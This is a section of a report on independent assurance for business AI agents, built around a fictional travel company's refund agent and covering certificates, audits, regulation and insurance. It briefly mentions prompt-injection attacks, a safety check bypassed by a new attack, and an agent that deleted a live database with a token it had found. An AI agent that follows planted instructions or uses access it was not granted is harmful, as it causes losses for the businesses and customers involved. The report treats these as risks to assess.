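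AIUC-1 covers a specific AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the standard, and Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes its six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Between them, they match five of the six routes to harm closely. The certificate takes most organisations about four to eight weeks to obtain:

1. AIUC's staff collect policies and technical documents and look for gaps.
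2. They work with the company to close those gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful output.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm authorised to do these audits, so he is not a neutral source. He says AIUC helps to repair the system that it then tests, and a buyer should ask how it keeps the two jobs separate.

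Even so, AIUC-1 is the only one of the three established schemes here that requires someone to test how the AI behaves. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI products had obtained the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. If those tests were spread evenly over nine kinds of failure, each kind would get about 100, and passing all 100 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. A buyer should therefore ask how many tests were run for each kind of failure and how many the product failed.

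Ternwick could seek an AIUC-1 certificate for its refund agent. If it bought a certified agent from a vendor instead, the certificate would not cover the documents, permissions and tools that Ternwick connected to the agent. Hallucination tests would be unlikely to include Ternwick's booking terms either.

### The October offering

On 19 October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a partnership. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes assurance for AI agents that combines an AIUC-1 assessment with a SOC 2 report. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

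Combining a type 2 SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 testing makes sense because each covers something the other doesn't. The report can show that the vendor's staff removed old access tokens every month, and the testing can show whether the agent follows instructions in an email.

"Comprehensive" is too strong, though. A vendor's certificate still leaves out everything that Ternwick adds, and neither part stops employees from using personal accounts.

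The offering includes quarterly retesting, which is an advantage over a yearly report. (AIUC separately updates the standard every quarter.) But if a provider replaces its model at a random time, the new model will run for an average of six or seven weeks, and at most three months, before the next round of tests. Ternwick should ask for the date of the latest round and the model version that AIUC tested.

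### An accountant's report on the AI itself

Some accounting firms now report directly on AI systems. PwC sells an "AI Risk Report", which it prepares under AICPA standards. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* lists governance, risk management, security, privacy, and the integrity of model development and deployment as subjects for such work, and an accountant could cover most of these without prompting the model.

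Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at AICPA, expects reviews of how well a system functions to take place mainly at developers, and reviews of deployers to focus more on governance, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. Kostelec calls this "still very much an emerging area". CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) acknowledged that many accounting firms were still only exploring AI assurance in July 2025, so a buyer should ask how many such reports a firm has completed.

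A report on governance wouldn't show how often the agent pays the wrong person, which is the figure Ternwick's insurer most needs. Because there are few recognised criteria, the company and the accountant have to agree on some in advance. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware calls this "scope negotiation". Ternwick should use it to get the payment limits and an acceptable error rate into the criteria. Richard Jackson of EY says an AI system for booking a holiday doesn't need the precision of one that performs heart surgery. Likewise, Ternwick can accept a higher error rate for answers about breakfast hours than for refunds.

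Agreed-upon procedures may suit Ternwick better than their low status suggests. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy*, which advertises this service, notes that SOC reports were never meant to validate an AI system's accuracy. An accountant could draw 300 of the agent's decisions at random, compare each with the booking terms and report, say, that four were wrong. The report would give no opinion on whether four is too many, but the insurer can decide that for itself and would probably learn more from the number than from a favourable opinion on Ternwick's AI policies.

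A report's title is a poor guide to what the buyer is getting. Because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places, Supkis Cheek's colleagues call their product an "evaluation report". Ternwick should check the text for the standard the assessor followed and the level of assurance. If the report gives neither, it may be closer to a consultant's advice than to assurance.

### What a red-team report adds

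A red-team report has no fixed form, and its author needs no licence. It usually describes a few weeks of attacks on one version of a system. A detailed report is better evidence of how well the system resists planted instructions and jailbreaks, and keeps secrets, than any SOC 2 report or ISO certificate, because testers have tried to make it fail in these ways.

A red-team report is weaker evidence about ordinary work. Testers who spend their time trying to steal money may never ask about cancellation rules, or notice that the agent confused the morning and evening flights to Lisbon. They also can't establish whether the clerk has done the morning check since January. So Ternwick could give its insurer a red-team report for the attacks and an accountant's report for the daily routine, provided both cover the same version of the agent.

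### What Ternwick inherits from its provider

The provider of Ternwick's model publishes a free system card with each new version. The card may contain useful results, such as the share of planted instructions that the model followed. But the provider chose what to test and what to publish, and it tested the model, not Ternwick's system. If that share is low, Ternwick has a reason to shortlist the model.

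Outside assessors now work inside two of the largest providers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

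OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. Outside readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check the strongest evidence for it.

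These arrangements improve on system cards alone because people outside the provider can see what it leaves out. But they are of limited use to Ternwick, because this kind of research concerns the dangers of the most capable models. METR is unlikely to check whether a travel company's assistant uses the current booking terms.

### Does any law require an outside review?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law that requires an outside review of an ordinary business assistant. Ternwick's public assistant and refund agent therefore probably don't legally need one, though particular uses can make a review mandatory.

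The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

Even then, outside review will be the exception. For recruitment and most of the other listed uses, the provider checks its own system against the law. An outside body has to take part in the check for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products that already need an outside safety check. A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign a competent person to oversee it, but it doesn't have to hire an assessor.

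Ternwick could still become responsible for the full assessment if its HR manager regularly uses the general staff chatbot to rank CVs. This may count as giving a general-purpose system a high-risk use, in which case the law can treat Ternwick as the provider. The simplest solution is to forbid this use or buy a product intended for recruitment.

New York City does require an outside audit of some hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it, and must publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so it would not reveal that a candidate had hidden an instruction in a CV.

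Most American proposals from 2026 concern the makers of the most powerful models. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the director of a federal AI centre would license "independent verification organisations" (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). These organisations would audit developers with revenues above $500 million (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) twice a year (IAPP, *A view from DC*). The Illinois legislature has passed a bill, SB 315, that also requires independent audits of such developers. The federal draft includes a three-year restriction on state laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), so it could conflict with the Illinois bill.

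California's SB 813 could be more relevant to a company like Ternwick. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a voluntary scheme that covers applications as well as models and gives companies some legal immunity in return for outside testing. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor agreed in June 2026 to coordinate it with another bill, AB 1405, to set standards for outside assessments.

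A legal duty would not settle what the assessor should test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. For the next few years, a contract is more likely than a law to require Ternwick to get an outside review. Sigman reports that large companies increasingly ask their suppliers for proof of how they govern AI, and an insurer can make such proof a condition of cover. Unlike a law, a contract would let Ternwick negotiate which systems are reviewed, against which criteria and at what level of assurance.

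## How far can an assessor and a favourable report be trusted?

A company that orders an outside review usually chooses the assessor, pays the fee and helps set the scope. It may also decide who can read the report. Each of these powers could help it get a favourable result without improving its system. For example, Ternwick could leave the refund agent's emails out of the scope and show its insurer an accurate report that covers only payments.

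An assessor may have a stake in the result. It may have designed the safeguard it is judging, or hope for more work from the same client, and either gives it a reason to report favourably. A firm that sells filters has the opposite incentive, because it gains from finding that a system needs one.

### When the client pays

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues let some factories go on choosing and paying their auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated.

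Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. The new arrangement changed how auditors were paid, assigned and checked. Auditors working under it were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited began to pollute less. The experiment made all three changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a test of a chatbot.

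A vendor can also try several assessors and show only the best report. Suppose half of all vendors have good safeguards, and an assessor passes 90% of the good vendors and 10% of the bad ones. If each vendor uses one assessor, a vendor with a favourable report has a 90% chance of being good. If every vendor can try up to three such assessors and hide the failures, 27% of the bad vendors will get at least one pass, and the chance that a vendor with a favourable report is good falls to 79%. Ternwick should therefore ask its vendor about reviews it abandoned or never published.

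### How accountancy manages the same conflict

Clients pay financial auditors too, and the arrangement has sometimes failed badly. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. In 2002, the United States barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

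Accountants now need a licence, must follow independence rules, face inspections and can be sued for careless work. Even so, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. An audit with too little evidence may still reach the right conclusion.

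Some reviewers of AI systems are subject to more of these protections than others. An accountant who issues a SOC 2 report is licensed and must follow independence rules. Other accountants review the firm's work every three years, but the PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 reports, and an accounting licence does not prove skill in testing AI. Accreditation bodies check the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and international rules bar those firms from certifying a management system they have advised on in the past two years. No such body checks red-teaming firms, and their contracts may limit their liability to the fee they charge.

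An insurer that relies on Ternwick's report may have no claim against the assessor if the report is wrong. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had relied on the audited accounts when buying shares. The insurer should ask the assessor to agree in writing that the insurer may rely on the report.

### The White House accord

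On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection for the most capable models. A company sets up controls, an internal team checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees everything.

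The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Schellman sells AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from rules that favour established firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut.

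Critics with less to gain make similar objections. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The deadlines the White House published in December do not close these gaps. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards that the auditor may use. The auditors have no deadline for completing their work.

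The accord gives Ternwick little direct help. It covers the makers of the most capable models, and the auditors report to a committee of the developer's own board, so customers may never see the results. If a provider mentions its accord audit in a sales pitch, Ternwick should ask for the scope and the findings.

### Hundreds of nearly identical reports

SOC 2 reports have much clearer rules than the accord, but a dispute in 2026 raised doubts about how well some auditors follow them. Delve is a startup that sells software to help companies prepare for security audits. In March, an anonymous group of former customers accused it of faking evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

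According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group used a leaked spreadsheet to allege that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. Delve denies the claims. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve says independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that the evidence its accusers call pre-filled consisted of standard templates.

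Templates could explain identical wording in the standard parts of a report, but they are a poor explanation for identical descriptions or test results for different companies' systems. The allegations concern one supplier, so they don't show how common poor SOC 2 reports are.

The case also shows how software suppliers can create a conflict of interest. A supplier that sends an auditor many clients can matter more to the auditor than any one of them. KPMG, which itself sells SOC 2 audits, cites a Journal of Accountancy article that lists undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to an auditor's independence in such arrangements.

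Ternwick can check its vendor's report without special expertise. It can confirm that the auditor has a licence, ask for the firm's latest peer review, and see whether the report describes the product Ternwick actually uses. If every test passed, Ternwick should ask how many records the auditor sampled, though such a result is not necessarily suspicious. IANS Research warns that if a certificate is flawed, the companies that relied on it may bear the legal consequences.

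### Proposals for reform

The main proposals differ in whom they are meant to help.

| Proposal | Main audience | Main remedy | What Ternwick can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government roadmap | The whole assurance market | Shared ethics, skills and rules on access to information | A list of skills and information to ask about |
| *Going pro?* | Policymakers and assessors | Separate qualifications for different kinds of work | Checking for experience with the same kind of system |
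| Center for Democracy and Technology | Policymakers | Careful choice of which risks and uses an assessment covers | Starting from the harms that matter to its customers |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Developers of the most capable models | Levels of assurance, accredited auditors and a body to oversee them | Disclosure of conflicts and conclusions that expire |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, though independent assessors are a fairly small part of it. The department planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need and specify what information they should receive. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund. A voluntary code would help honest assessors explain good practice to clients, but an assessor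 could ignore it. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so these plans may change.

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, testing, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical, legal and risk-management skills, but disagreed about how to apply them. Many wanted certification for assessors, though Groves and colleagues warn that it is no "silver bullet". They recommend separate tracks, so that an assessor could qualify for work in finance, for example, without claiming expertise in social media. They also want reforms to help both the companies that deploy AI and those that develop it.

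In their glossary, Groves and colleagues challenge a common use of the word "independent". They call an assessor who has a contract with the company under review a second party, and reserve "third party" for reviewers without one, such as those a government appoints. By this definition, any assessor Ternwick hires is a second party. Groves and colleagues accept that the distinction is not always clear in practice. Ternwick's insurer could get closer to a third-party review by choosing and paying the assessor.

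The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Bogen worked on both this article and *Going pro?*, so their advice is not entirely independent.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the most detailed proposal. They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise as the auditor sees more and takes less on trust:

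- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information and covers more of the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to accept still fewer assumptions. It is not yet feasible.
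- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

The paper also calls for accredited auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for AI companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and a body like the PCAOB could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which could gain from more demand for audits.

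Ternwick doesn't need an auditor to inspect a provider's training process. It can still apply the principle that an assessor should take less on trust, which is easier in a small system. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions that would invalidate it, such as a change of model.

### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires outside bias audits of some hiring tools but leaves companies a lot of discretion. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, reports that student investigators searched for evidence of compliance at 391 employers. They found published audit results from 18, or about 5%, and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

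The law applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in choosing candidates, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes no audit has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law. An employer with an embarrassing audit also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply after all.

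Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

In a separate 2024 study, Lara Groves and other researchers interviewed 16 people involved with the audits and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system, partly because it did not clearly define an independent auditor. Desai makes the same complaint about the White House accord. The New York evidence shows that a vague duty can produce few public audits, but not whether the audits that took place made hiring fairer.

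### Do certified companies lose less?

No published study seems to link an AI certificate to fewer incidents or smaller losses. The certificates are new, and companies rarely publish details of their losses. The closest comparison is Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate for ordinary computer security. It requires five basic measures: firewalls, safe settings, timely software updates, control over user access and protection against malicious software.

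The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This figure probably overstates the effect of the certificate, because organisations that seek one may already be more careful and may differ in size or industry. A fair test would compare certified companies with similar uncertified companies that had made a similar number of claims beforehand.

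Other evidence suggests that the five measures themselves help. In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University found that the measures fully or partly protected against nearly all of 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. Much of this protection is dependable, because an update that repairs a flaw keeps working however an attacker words a message.

A filter against planted instructions gives no such guarantee, so the Cyber Essentials result doesn't apply to an AI certificate based mainly on filters or policies. That result gives more support to checks of firm limits, such as software that refunds only the card used for the booking.

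### What insurers exclude, cover and ask for

Insurers have begun to exclude some AI losses from ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes, which would exclude almost any claim arising from the use of AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions insurers have requested, because the delay leaves companies unsure what their policies will cover.

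An insurance policy may not pay out even if it does not mention AI. Many policies were written with break-ins or deceived employees in mind, so whether a claim is paid can depend on whether the loss came from hacking or another kind of failure. The table shows how this might affect Ternwick, though the outcome depends on the exact wording of each policy.

| Loss | Policy that might pay | Possible gap |
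|---|---|---|
| A customer claims for wrong passport advice | Professional liability | An AI exclusion |
| A planted instruction makes the agent pay a stranger | Crime or cyber | The policy requires a break-in or a deceived employee |
| The chatbot sends customers' records to an outsider | Cyber | The policy requires unauthorised access to a computer |
| The agent refunds 18 customers who are owed nothing | Possibly none | Nobody attacked Ternwick, and no customer has a claim |

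Ternwick should put these four examples to its broker and get the answers in writing.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the startup Armilla began to offer a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. Insurers at Lloyd's of London provide the cover, and Armilla assesses the system first. If the expected accuracy is 95%, a single wrong answer may not lead to a payment, because the policy allows for some mistakes. A buyer should check whether the policy covers individual mistakes or only a general decline in performance.

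AIUC offers insurance linked to its AIUC-1 certificate. This could improve its testing if AIUC bears part of the losses from agents it wrongly approves. If it earns its money mainly from selling certificates and policies, it has a stronger incentive to approve more agents.

Ordinary insurers don't generally seem to require an AI certificate, and many rely on written questions. A company that answers them wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics company, because the company had misstated how widely it used an extra login check. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed. Before Ternwick tells an insurer that a clerk approves every refund above £1,000, it should check that its records show this.

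### Questions for an assessor

Ternwick should ask these questions before it hires an assessor and put the important answers in the contract. It can also ask its vendors the same questions about any report they provide.

| Subject | Question | Failure that the question addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Who will do the work, and have they tested this kind of system before? | A testing company in Singapore's pilot claimed that 10,000 prompts were enough for a task that needed about 92,000 |
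| Tests | How many attempts will you make at each kind of failure, and can you change your attacks when they fail? | Claude Code's safety check passed 720 tests, but a researcher then defeated it with a different attack |
| Access | Will you see the live settings and every account and token the system can use? | PocketOS's agent deleted a live database with a token it had found |
| Exclusions | What will you leave out, and who decided that? | Copilot let customers' staff read HR documents because of loose file permissions, which a review of the product alone could miss |
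| Conflicts | Did you design, sell or repair anything you will review, and did a supplier introduce you to us? | Delve's accusers allege that it sent customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks |
| Freedom to report | Can the client edit, delay or withhold your findings, and will readers be told if it does? | Outsiders could find audit results for only 18 of 391 New York employers |
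| Retesting | Which changes make your conclusion out of date, and who will tell you about them? | DPD's chatbot swore at a customer after what the company called a system update |
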